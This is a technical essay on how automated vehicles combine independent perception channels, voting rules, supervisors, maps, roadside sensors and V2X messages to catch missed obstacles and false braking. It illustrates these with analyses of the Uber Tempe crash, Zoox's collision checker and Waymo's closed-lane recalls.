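$$\text{either: } \; m_{AB} \text{ missed}, \quad f_A + f_B - f_{AB} \text{ false interventions}$$

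$$\text{both: } \; m_A + m_B - m_{AB} \text{ missed}, \quad f_{AB} \text{ false interventions}$$

Suppose two channels each miss 100 of a million real obstacles, including 10 that both miss. A vehicle that encounters ten obstacles an hour would take 100,000 hours to encounter a million. In that time, each channel also reports 400 obstacles that aren't there, including 20 that both report.

With a third channel of the same quality, the car can brake when any two of the three report an obstacle. Suppose each pair of channels shares 10 misses and 20 ghosts, and all three share 4 misses and 8 ghosts.

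| Rule | Missed objects | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 100 | 400 |
| Brake if either of two reports an obstacle | 10 | 780 |
| Brake only if both report it | 190 | 20 |
| Brake if two out of three report it | 22 | 44 |

Compared with using one channel, requiring two channels to agree makes driving smoother but causes the car to miss almost twice as many objects.

The best rule depends on how often false braking causes a crash. If every missed object leads to a crash and one false intervention in 100 does, the "either" rule gives about 18 crashes, two-out-of-three voting 22 and the "both" rule 190. If one false intervention in 20 causes a crash, the "either" rule gives 49 and voting 24. The "either" rule and voting give the same number of crashes when about one false intervention in 60 causes a crash.

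False braking causes some crashes. According to an NHTSA recall file, a test car from the robotaxi company Zoox braked hard in San Francisco in April 2024 because its software wrongly predicted a collision, and a motorcycle coming up behind hit the car.

Voting works best when the channels have different weaknesses. In heavy snow, a camera and a lidar that both fail to detect a car can outvote a radar that has found it. The software also has to decide whether two reports a few metres apart refer to the same object. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that if a car switches to its fallback whenever two perception systems differ, it will stop for many differences that do not matter.

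Electronics360 describes some designs that give more weight to whichever sensor usually performs better in the current conditions. One way to do this is to multiply odds. Suppose the odds of a stopped car in this stretch of lane are 1 to 10,000 before any measurement, and the lidar returns are 100,000 times likelier if a car is there. The odds rise to 10 to 1. If the camera detects nothing and the software uses a camera miss rate of 1 in 100, the odds fall to 1 to 10, and the software discards the car. If the software used the correct miss rate for the dark, 1 in 2, the odds would fall only to 5 to 1. The result therefore depends on accurate information about when each sensor is weak, which Tesla's degradation detector often failed to provide in time.

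A designer can also give a simpler channel a veto over the planner. If the veto can only add braking, the car follows the "either" rule, because the planner still brakes for the objects on its own list. Perception Simplex works this way. A veto that can cancel braking produces the "both" rule instead, and Ford's requirement of the highest confidence score before emergency braking had a similar effect.

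### Merging the sensors too early

These rules assume that the channels' outputs stay separate until the decision to brake. Many cars merge their sensor data earlier, in fusion software that produces one object list for everything downstream.

If that software keeps an object only when both sensors confirm it, 190 of the million obstacles never reach the list, so the planner and the monitor both miss them. Letting either one trigger the brakes doesn't help. If each sensor had its own route to the brakes, the car would miss only 10.

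Fusion can instead keep any object that either sensor reports. Hanselaar and colleagues describe a design that treats space as free only if two perception systems both consider it free. The planner then receives false detections early enough to slow gently or drive around them. But both channels now depend on the fusion software, and a fault in it can remove an object from both.

Electronics360 gives the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla Model S as an example of sensors without redundancy. The camera system failed to identify a light-coloured lorry crossing the road. The car also had radar, but Tesla had not fully set up its perception system to use the radar as a backup.

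### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's lidar, radar and cameras all fed one perception process, which gave some sensors priority over others and favoured recent detections.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
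|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
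| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar estimated the pedestrian's speed at the first detection. When the lidar detected her 0.4 s later, the software treated her as a new object with no history, so it could not determine her velocity. Each time the software changed her classification, it erased her history again. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, however the software classified her. The software also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

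She was therefore on the object list for most of the approach, but with the wrong predicted path. An RSS monitor using that list would probably not have braked until she appeared in the car's lane.

At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. Because Uber was concerned about false alarms, it had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while the car checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this pause began.

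When the pause ended, 0.2 s before impact, the software calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, steered 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car lost far more time between first detecting the pedestrian and recognizing an emergency (4.4 s) than it did in the one-second pause. If it had started braking 1.2 s before impact but kept to Uber's limit on how fast braking could increase, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

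### The Volvo's disabled emergency braking

The XC90 came with its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which used a separate radar and camera. Both features switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars operated on the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command should take priority if Volvo's and Uber's systems each sent a braking command.

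Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement to estimate what its system would have done. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

That result is probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The system could avoid or reduce pedestrian collisions at up to 43 mph, and the test car was travelling at 43 to 45 mph for most of the approach. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

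The NTSB concluded that disabling the Volvo system without fully replacing its functions had removed a layer of redundancy. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it moved its radars to another frequency, left the Volvo system on, and worked with Volvo on rules for handling conflicting brake commands. It also removed the one-second pause and let braking increase four times as fast. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though it was testing at 25 mph or less at the time.

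Uber later revised the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version classified the woman correctly at 88 m and started braking more than 4 s before the original impact.

### A supervisor that can take over

Emergency braking is a limited fallback, because stopping in the fast lane or in a tunnel can be dangerous. Törngren and colleagues propose a second channel, called a supervisor, that can also drive the car to a safer place, such as the side of the road. The supervisor has its own highly reliable sensors and a simpler model of the surroundings, but it shares the steering, brakes and power supply with the main channel.

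The supervisor runs two processes. One checks the main channel for errors and determines when the supervisor should take control. The other continuously plans a safe manoeuvre, so that one is ready if the supervisor takes control. The main channel sends the supervisor its sensor status, object list and intended path. The supervisor can send back a regular signal to show that it is working. If that signal stops, the main channel takes the car to a safe state.

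The supervisor takes over under two kinds of conditions. Internal conditions are problems with the main channel, such as a reported fault or a difference between its planned path and the path the supervisor observes. External conditions concern the traffic around the car. If the estimated risk over the next few seconds exceeds a limit, the main channel should start its own safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor takes over if it does not.

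This division is clear for broken hardware but less clear when a channel misses an object even though nothing has broken. Törngren and colleagues leave open which channel should handle such performance limits. They expect simpler, more cautious perception to catch some of the main channel's misses but also to create false alarms, and they do not expect it to overcome every limitation.

### Arbitration in the Safety Shell

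The Safety Shell gives the car several complete driving channels, each with its own perception and planner. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of automated test drives in which hardware and software faults caused 14% of handovers to the human driver, while functions inadequate for the situation caused 69%. Identical channels would share those inadequacies, so the design uses channels that differ from each other.

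An arbiter, the software that chooses between the channels, checks every channel's planned path against every channel's view of the surroundings. If channel 2 detects a pedestrian that channel 1 has missed, channel 1's path therefore looks dangerous. The risk of path $j$ according to perception system $i$, at a future time $\tau$, is

$$R_{ij}(\tau) = \sum_E P_{E,ij}(\tau)\,S_{E,ij}(\tau)$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability of a harmful event $E$ and $S$ is its severity. For collisions with people or vehicles, severity runs from 1 to 2 depending on the impact speed. The simulations used a risk limit of 0.25, so a collision of severity 1 exceeds it at an estimated probability of 25%. Hanselaar and colleagues set this limit by their own sense of what felt unreasonable.

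The arbiter then calculates how long the car could stay on each path before emergency braking would no longer keep the risk below the limit. This is the last safe intervention time. In the simulations, the arbiter repeated these steps every 0.1 s:

1. If at least 2 s have passed since the last switch, and a channel it prefers to the current one has a safe path, it selects the preferred channel. A path counts as safe if at least 1.9 s remain before the last safe intervention.
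2. Otherwise, it looks for a safe alternative to the current channel. It considers each alternative only when the current channel's remaining time has fallen to a value set for that alternative, 1.5 s for the second channel and 1.0 s for the third.
3. If it finds no alternative, it stays with the current channel until 0.4 s remain, then starts emergency braking along the safest available path.

The delay in the second step gives a channel time to correct a brief error or drop a ghost. Engineers can set it from the braking they want passengers to feel. For speed $v$, desired braking $a_i$ and maximum braking $a_L$, the time is

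$$t_i = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_i} - \frac{1}{a_L}\right)$$

At 20 m/s, with desired braking of 3.5 m/s² and a maximum of 8 m/s², this gives 1.6 s.

In one simulation, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel placed them at the edge, about to cross. The arbiter kept the preferred channel with 1.6 s remaining. At 1.5 s, it switched to the second channel, which continued the journey safely.

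For the stopped car on the motorway, emergency braking at 6 m/s² takes 85 m. If only the second channel detects the car, the remaining time falls to 1.5 s at a gap of 133 m, and the arbiter switches to that channel if it has a safe path. At 98 m the arbiter would have to brake hard. The Safety Shell's delay and Uber's one-second pause both give false alarms time to disappear. But the Safety Shell waits only while the approaching vehicle can still stop, whereas Uber's pause began when the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash.

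### What the simulations tested

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with other architectures at target speeds of 29 to 90 km/h. They introduced errors into chosen channels, such as a missed pedestrian in the lane or a missed oncoming car at a junction. They counted a trip as completed if the car reached its goal in a reasonable time.

| Architecture | Crashes when the main channel misses an object | Trips completed despite that miss | Crashes when two channels miss the same object | Trips completed with a ghost pedestrian in the lane |
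|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | Not affected |
| Second perception system that can force a stop | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two perception systems with combined free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three perception systems, any of which can force RSS braking | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell with two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell with three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

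The ghost object appeared only in the second channel. Designs that could only force a stop or restrict the planner's commands braked at 8 m/s² for it. The Safety Shell's peak braking averaged 0.2 m/s², because its arbiter could switch to a channel that had planned a way around the ghost. Both versions of the Safety Shell also handled cases where two channels missed different objects, although the two-channel version needed emergency braking.

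The figures of 0% and 100% result largely from the choice of errors. The third channel always detected the object that the other two missed, so the results show how each design responds to a correct warning but not how often a car would receive one. Apart from the introduced errors, every perception system accurately predicted other road users' movements for 3 s. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

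*Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation* (Selva Kumar, 2024) compares two existing driving systems in the CARLA simulator and reports a scene in which both missed a bicycle. No arbiter could have detected the bicycle from their outputs.

A persistent ghost can also block every path and leave the car unable to move. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of doubtful objects or asking a remote operator once the car has stopped, but they leave this to future work. Reducing the weight of an object that only one channel detects would again risk discarding a real one.

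### Separate safety channels in current products

Zoox's robotaxis have a collision checker that runs beside the main driving software. Zoox (2026) says it checks the planned path independently, "using its own perception and algorithms", and decides whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) calls this power a veto. The "either" rule therefore seems to apply to obstacles in the planned path, at least when the checker judges a collision close enough to act on.

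Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement for the collision-avoidance team, describes the checker as processing raw data from the vehicle's sensor suite with geometric algorithms and deep learning, under tight limits on computing power. Using raw data lets the checker avoid relying on the main system's object list, and the geometric algorithms could find objects that no network recognises. But the reference to the vehicle's sensor suite suggests that the two channels share at least some sensors. Zoox's account of its safety case does not specify which sensors they share, whether the networks share training data, or whether the checker has its own computer and power supply. It also gives no rates for missed objects or false interventions by the checker.

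Zoox's overall estimate of collision, injury and death rates covers its driving software and combines simulation with road data. Because simulation poorly reproduces situations that are difficult for perception, Zoox stages them on closed courses. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Zoox told Axios that it had 3 million miles of real-world driving data. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate is below one per million miles.

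Mobileye's design separates the sensors more clearly, because its camera channel shares none with its radar and lidar channel. The 2021 description in Electronics360 does not specify whether the channels share computers, training data or pretrained networks. It also calls the radar and lidar channel a backup without explaining when it can act. If the backup can force braking whenever it detects an obstacle, two channels like those in the first example would miss 10 objects in a million. If it takes over only when the camera channel reports a fault, it does not act when the camera channel simply misses an object, and the car still misses 100 in a million.

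General Motors and Waymo both described duplicated critical systems, overlapping sensor views and independent collision avoidance in early safety reports. Törngren and colleagues reviewed those reports in 2018 and found little detail about how either company resolved disagreements between its channels.

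## Maps, roadside sensors and vehicle communication as separate channels

All the sensors on a car share roughly the same viewpoint. A map, a sensor on a mast, another vehicle or a road authority may have information that the car's own sensors cannot collect. Each can be an additional channel, although the information may be out of date by the time the monitor uses it, and some of it comes from perception software much like the car's.

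| Channel | What it supplies | Route to the car | Typical age | What it can share with onboard perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior map | Road surface, fixed structures, lanes, permanent speed limits | Stored in the car, with downloaded updates | Days to months | The sensors that work out the car's position |
| Closure data | Closed lanes and ramps, temporary limits | Mobile internet | Minutes, or hours if crews change their plans | The car's position |
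| Roadside sensor | Objects in one fixed area | Radio | Tenths of a second | Type of detector and training data |
| Another car's object list | Objects around that car | Radio | Tenths of a second | Often the same software |
| A road user's own position | One vehicle or person | Radio | Tenths of a second | Satellite positioning |

Outside information is easiest to justify when it can only make the car more cautious. In the earlier notation, $A$ is the set of accelerations that the distance rule permits for the objects on the car's own list. If $M$ is a list of objects and restrictions from outside, the monitor can permit

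$$A' = A \cap \bigcap_{j \in M} A_j$$

which is never larger than $A$. If no message arrives, $M$ is empty and the car drives as it would have done anyway. A false entry can cause needless braking, but it cannot delete a real obstacle that the car has found for itself.

### Comparing a live scan with a map

To check a lidar scan against a prior map, software works out the car's position and heading, then calculates how far each beam should travel before it hits a mapped surface. If the measured distance is much shorter, something not on the map is blocking the beam. In the motorway example, beams that should have continued down an empty lane would return from the stopped car, and no network would have to recognise it.

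A surveyed map also helps because it records the road's dips and slopes, which a detector might otherwise mistake for obstacles.

The comparison is only as good as the car's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is wrong by $e$ metres sideways and $\delta$ radians in heading, a mapped surface at distance $x$ seems to shift sideways by up to

$$m(x) = e + x\delta$$

A lateral position error of 0.3 m and a heading error of 0.2° together shift the map by 0.65 m at a distance of 101 m, so a crash barrier 0.5 m outside the lane can appear to be inside it. A pitch error of 0.1° moves the expected road surface up or down by 0.18 m at the same distance, which is enough to hide low debris.

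Cars usually find their precise position by matching lidar or camera data to the map, so a map-based check still depends on the onboard sensors. A large position error tends to be obvious because the whole scene stops matching, except on a long, uniform stretch of road or tunnel, where a scan may look the same 50 m farther on. An error there does little harm to the obstacle check, since the expected free space is also the same, but the car could apply a mapped speed limit or closure 50 m too late.

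A map can hide an obstacle. If a lorry was parked on the hard shoulder during the survey and the mapping software kept it as a fixed structure, a lorry that stops there later will match the map. Repeated surveys reduce this risk. If each survey independently has a 20% chance of finding a vehicle in that spot, the chance that five surveys all find one is about 0.03%.

The map can also help the monitor interpret missing lidar returns. If the map shows a large sign 150 m ahead and the lidar gets no return from it, this suggests that the sensor cannot reach 150 m. If the farthest landmark the monitor can confirm is 60 m away, it can cap the speed at 24 m/s, as in the earlier fog example.

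### Ford's map and the Philadelphia work zone

Temporary changes are a weak point of stored maps. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's map gave a limit of 55 mph where the work-zone limit was 45 mph. According to the NTSB, 55 mph was the normal limit on that stretch, so the map was correct except for the temporary reduction.

The outdated speed limit probably made little difference to the crash, because the car was travelling at 72 mph and BlueCruise enforced neither the outdated limit nor the correct one. Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above a certain speed, but even the outdated limit of 55 mph was below that speed. Enforcing it would therefore have restored one of the car's two automatic responses, provided that the sensors detected the Elantra in time.

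The 10 mph error could still matter in a similar crash. If a car first detected the obstacle 13 m away, as the Ford did, and braked at 1 g after a 0.2 s delay, it would hit the obstacle at about 34 mph from an initial speed of 45 mph, and at about 47 mph from 55 mph.

A camera can read temporary signs, but the limit then depends on perception. A monitor could apply the lower of the mapped limit and the one on the sign. If the camera missed the sign, the mapped limit would still apply. A road authority could also send the temporary limit directly, but someone has to enter it when the roadworks begin and remove it when they end.

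### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The closures were planned in advance, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

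A monitor with accurate closure data could have addressed either cause. It would treat the closed lanes as an area the car must not enter, so it would not need to recognise cones, and it could reject a path into that area however the planner had ranked the hazards.

The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and allow more remote assistance. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

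The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places that closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

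Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing these entries and a car that seemed to try to get around a police traffic break. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

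These incidents are weak evidence about closure data as a channel, because it is unclear what data the cars had. The July recall report does not specify whether they had the Phoenix closure schedule. They may have had no data, late data, or correct data that the planner did not use properly. A suitable source was available in California, where the DMV's *Caltrans Commercial Wholesale Web Portal2* (2026) encourages manufacturers to use a state portal with lane-closure reports, current highway conditions and police incident data. The memo does not require them to use the portal, and it does not show whether Waymo did.

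Closure data also needs frequent updates, because crews may start early, finish late or move their cones. A car at 30 m/s travels 9 km in five minutes, so if it checks for closures only when it joins the freeway, it can reach one that began afterwards. The car should still look for cones and signs when no closure is listed, because driving into an unlisted closure can send it towards workers, whereas avoiding a lane that is actually open usually only leads to a detour.

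Waymo has used maps as a temporary safeguard in another recall. NHTSA records that, by 20 April 2026, the company had tightened weather restrictions on its fleet and updated the vehicles' maps while it developed a remedy for vehicles driving into flooded roads. A map can mark roads that often flood, but showing which are currently flooded requires live information.

### Sensors beside the road

A roadside lidar can use an even simpler check than a car that compares its scan with a map. Because the lidar never moves, software can record the distance each beam normally measures. A beam that returns from much closer has hit something new. This check requires no neural network and no estimate of a moving car's position. Adjacent beams with shorter-than-normal readings indicate an object, and successive scans show its speed.

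This method can lose track of stopped cars. Roadside software often updates its record of the background to allow for growing plants or moved signs. If it treats anything that has been still for ten minutes as background, a broken-down car will then disappear from its output. The software therefore needs a rule to keep reporting objects in a traffic lane until they leave.

Cameras give a roadside unit better information about object types, but usually need neural networks to find and classify the objects. Height helps both sensors. Suppose a sensor is $H$ metres above the road and $d$ metres from the far side of a van of height $h$. Behind the van, a person of height $c$ is completely hidden for a distance of

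$$s = \frac{(h-c)\,d}{H-h}$$

A roadside sensor mounted 8 m up, looking over a van 2.5 m high and 20 m away, can't detect a child 1.1 m tall who is within about 5 m behind the van. A car's lidar 2 m above the road is lower than the van's roof, so on level ground the child stays hidden at any distance behind the van. A second roadside sensor facing the other way can cover the remaining 5 m.

The extra view gives the car more time to react. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 23 m to stop with a 0.5 s response and braking at 6 m/s², so the warning must come at least 1.7 s before the car would reach the child. If the child walks at 1.5 m/s and steps out from behind the van 1 m from the car's path, onboard sensors give 0.7 s of warning. A roadside sensor that detects the child 5 m from the path gives 3.3 s, or 2.9 s after a message delay of 0.4 s. But most people standing 5 m from the path will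 not walk into it, so the car would do better to slow down than to brake hard every time.

The Technical University of Munich's Providentia project built a roadside sensing system on the A9 motorway, with cameras and radar on gantries. The researchers compared its output with aerial images of the same traffic. Engineers can use such images as the separate reference they need to find objects that both the vehicle and the roadside system miss.

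### Parking garages that guide the car

Some driverless parking garages rely mainly on the building's sensors for safety. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch received German approval in November 2022 for such a system at Stuttgart Airport. Bosch's sensors monitor the aisles, and the garage sends the car the information it needs to move and steer. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops.

Moving perception from the car to the parking garage does not by itself create a second channel. If the garage's system uses the same object list to plan the route and check for obstacles, a child missing from that list will be missed at both steps, just as in a car that uses one list for both. The car's own parking sensors could provide a separate check if they can stop the car without approval from the garage's system.

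In the garage, the car can simply stop when messages fail to arrive. Suppose the garage sends ten messages a second, 1% of them are lost, and the car stops after three consecutive losses. If losses are independent, this happens about once in 28 hours of driving. A car moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.45 m in the 0.3 s spanned by three lost messages, and another 0.38 m while braking at 3 m/s². Losses tend to come in bursts, for instance behind a concrete pillar, so real stops would be more frequent, but an extra stop in a garage does little harm.

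A motorway car cannot treat silence from the roadside channel in the same way, because it passes through areas with no roadside equipment and stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. At most, it can stop relying on that channel and slow to a speed that its own sensors support.

### Messages between road users

A V2X collective perception message lists the objects that a car or roadside unit has detected. Other V2X messages contain the sender's own position, or a warning about roadworks or an approaching emergency vehicle.

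The position a road user broadcasts is the most independent of these channels, because nobody else has to detect that road user. A fire engine parked across a lane could broadcast its position whenever its warning lights are on. With such a broadcast, the cars in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation that hit stopped emergency vehicles would not have had to identify those vehicles by their shape. But the reported position has to be accurate, because an error of 3 m can put the fire engine in the wrong lane.

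Messages about detected objects also cover road users without communication equipment, but they repeat the sender's perception errors. The sender can report its uncertainty in these messages. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, list three confidence measures that the European standard provides: one for whether an object exists, one for its class, and one for each attribute, such as its distance. These help only if the sender calculates them properly. A neural detector that is confident in a wrong detection will send a high score with it.

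### Checking a car against a shared model

Castelino and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose using these messages to check perception while a car is driving. If the sensor ranges of $n$ connected vehicles and $k$ roadside units overlap, a road user in the shared area should appear in up to $n + k$ object lists. If the road user also transmits its position, that adds another source.

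The monitor matches reports of the same object and merges them into a common model of the surroundings. It then compares each car's own list of detected objects with that model. An object in the model but not on a car's list suggests that the car missed it, and the reverse suggests a false detection. In either case, the car can switch to a fallback system.

The result depends heavily on how the monitor merges conflicting reports, which the proposal leaves open. Suppose four cars with the same software approach the stopped car on the motorway and all miss it, while one roadside unit detects it. A majority vote would reject the roadside unit's report and leave the stopped car out of the model. Accepting any single report would keep the stopped car in, but would also pass each participant's false detections to all the others. The monitor should also exclude a car's own list of objects from the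 model used to check that car, because otherwise it would be checking the list partly against itself.

The monitor could run in the car or on a nearby roadside computer. A roadside computer has its own power and processing, so a fault in the car is less likely to affect it. But it receives only what the car transmits, and it adds delay. A monitor in the car can read far more of the car's internal data but has to share the car's resources. Castelino and colleagues suggest running sensor health checks in the car and perception checks outside it.

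Their work is a concept without test results. They plan to simulate a busy road, generate the messages each participant would send, and delete an object from one car's messages to test whether the monitor detects the miss. They also note that checking recorded messages afterwards would be more accurate than checking them live, because the software would have time to align them. Checking afterwards could not prevent a crash, but a roadside recording might reveal objects that both of a car's channels missed.

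### How far a car travels during a message delay

Suppose a roadside unit takes 0.1 s to scan the road and 0.1 s to process the scan, waits up to 0.1 s to send its next message, and needs another 0.05 s to deliver it. A car approaching at 32 m/s travels up to about 11 m in that time.

A lost message can add much more delay. Under the European rules for collective perception, a sender includes a new object in its next message, then repeats it only about once a second if it has not moved. If the first report of a stopped car is lost, the delay rises to about 1.35 s, or 43 m of travel.

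Even that may be acceptable, because a roadside unit can detect the stopped car long before the approaching car's own sensors do. The approaching car needs 101 m to stop. If it is 300 m away when the roadside unit detects the obstacle, the message can take up to 6.2 s and still arrive in time. The same delay would make a warning useless if the obstacle first appeared 110 m ahead.

With moving objects, the main difficulty is that the reported position is out of date. A car travelling at 30 m/s moves 15 m in half a second. The receiver can correct for this by assuming constant speed, but if the other car has meanwhile begun to brake at 6 m/s², the correction is wrong by

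$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 \times t^2$$

The position error is 0.75 m after 0.5 s, 3 m after 1 s and 12 m after 2 s. With an error of 12 m, the monitor may treat two reports of one car as two cars and raise a false alarm about a missed car. Castelino and colleagues suggest rejecting vehicle data delayed beyond a set limit, but warn that this could also reject a report that matters for safety.

### How independent outside information really is

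A roadside unit has its own viewpoint, power supply and sensors, which removes several of the common causes described earlier. It may still use a neural detector trained on the same kind of data as the car's detector, and heavy fog can affect both. The earlier experiments with image classifiers are a reason not to assume that such detectors fail independently. A unit that instead compares lidar distances with a recorded background avoids the dependence on similar training data.

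Some data that seems to come from outside a car was originally collected by cars. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) announces a pilot in which Waymo's vehicles report potholes to cities and state transport departments through the navigation service Waze. If a fleet used a map built from its own reports, anything its perception always missed would be missing from the map too. The pothole reports are less prone to this problem because they also use the vehicles' physical feedback systems, so a wheel can register a pothole that no camera has recognised.

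V2X systems use digital signatures to confirm that a message came from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered it. As with signed sensor data, a valid signature does not make the contents true, so an attacker who takes control of an authorised roadside unit can still invent or omit objects. This can cause a crash if the monitor accepts a "road clear" message as a reason to dismiss its own detection. If outside data can only add restrictions, the attacker can make the car brake but cannot make it ignore another vehicle that its own sensors have found.

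A graded response limits the harm from false warnings. Suppose a car receives a message reporting a stopped car 400 m ahead, but its own sensors can confirm objects only within 60 m. It can slow from 32 m/s to 24 m/s at a gentle 1.5 m/s², which takes about 150 m. It can then stop within 60 m if the obstacle is real, and it loses a few seconds if the warning is false.

Silence from a roadside unit is also ambiguous, because the unit may have found nothing or may be broken, out of range or jammed. The lack of a message is therefore not evidence that the lane is clear. Collective perception messages can partly solve this by including the area that the sender is observing. A current message that covers the lane and lists no objects is some evidence that the lane is clear, though it is only as reliable as the detector that produced it.

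### Deployment in 2026

European standards for collective perception have been available since 2023, and Volkswagen has fitted V2X radios to the Golf since 2019. In its August 2024 plan, the US Department of Transportation set a goal of having V2X on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028.

Coverage limits what these systems can contribute. Let $p$ be the car's own miss rate, $c$ the share of relevant encounters that roadside sensors cover, $a$ the share of reports that arrive in time, and $\beta$ the share of the car's misses that the roadside unit also misses. The remaining miss rate is

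$$p\,\big(1 - c\,a\,(1-\beta)\big)$$

If sensors covered 20% of encounters, 95% of reports arrived in time and $\beta$ were 0.1, the miss rate would fall by 17%. Making the two detectors fully independent would raise the reduction only to 19%. The US target is for radio equipment, and many of the equipped sites may have no object sensors, so the real gain could be much smaller.

Independence matters far more where coverage is complete. At a junction where sensors cover everything and 99% of reports arrive in time, a $\beta$ of 0.1 leaves 11% of the car's misses uncaught, while a $\beta$ of 0.01 leaves 2%. Engineers can therefore make a stronger case for a monitored junction or tunnel than for a whole road network.

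A stopped car can warn an approaching car by radio only if both have the equipment. If 30% of cars have it, both cars are equipped in 9% of encounters. Many of the cars that break down are old. In the two BlueCruise crashes, the stationary vehicles were a 1999 Honda, a 2006 Toyota and a 2012 Hyundai, all built before carmakers sold V2X radios in ordinary cars. A roadside sensor could have reported any of them, and only the approaching Ford would have needed a receiver.
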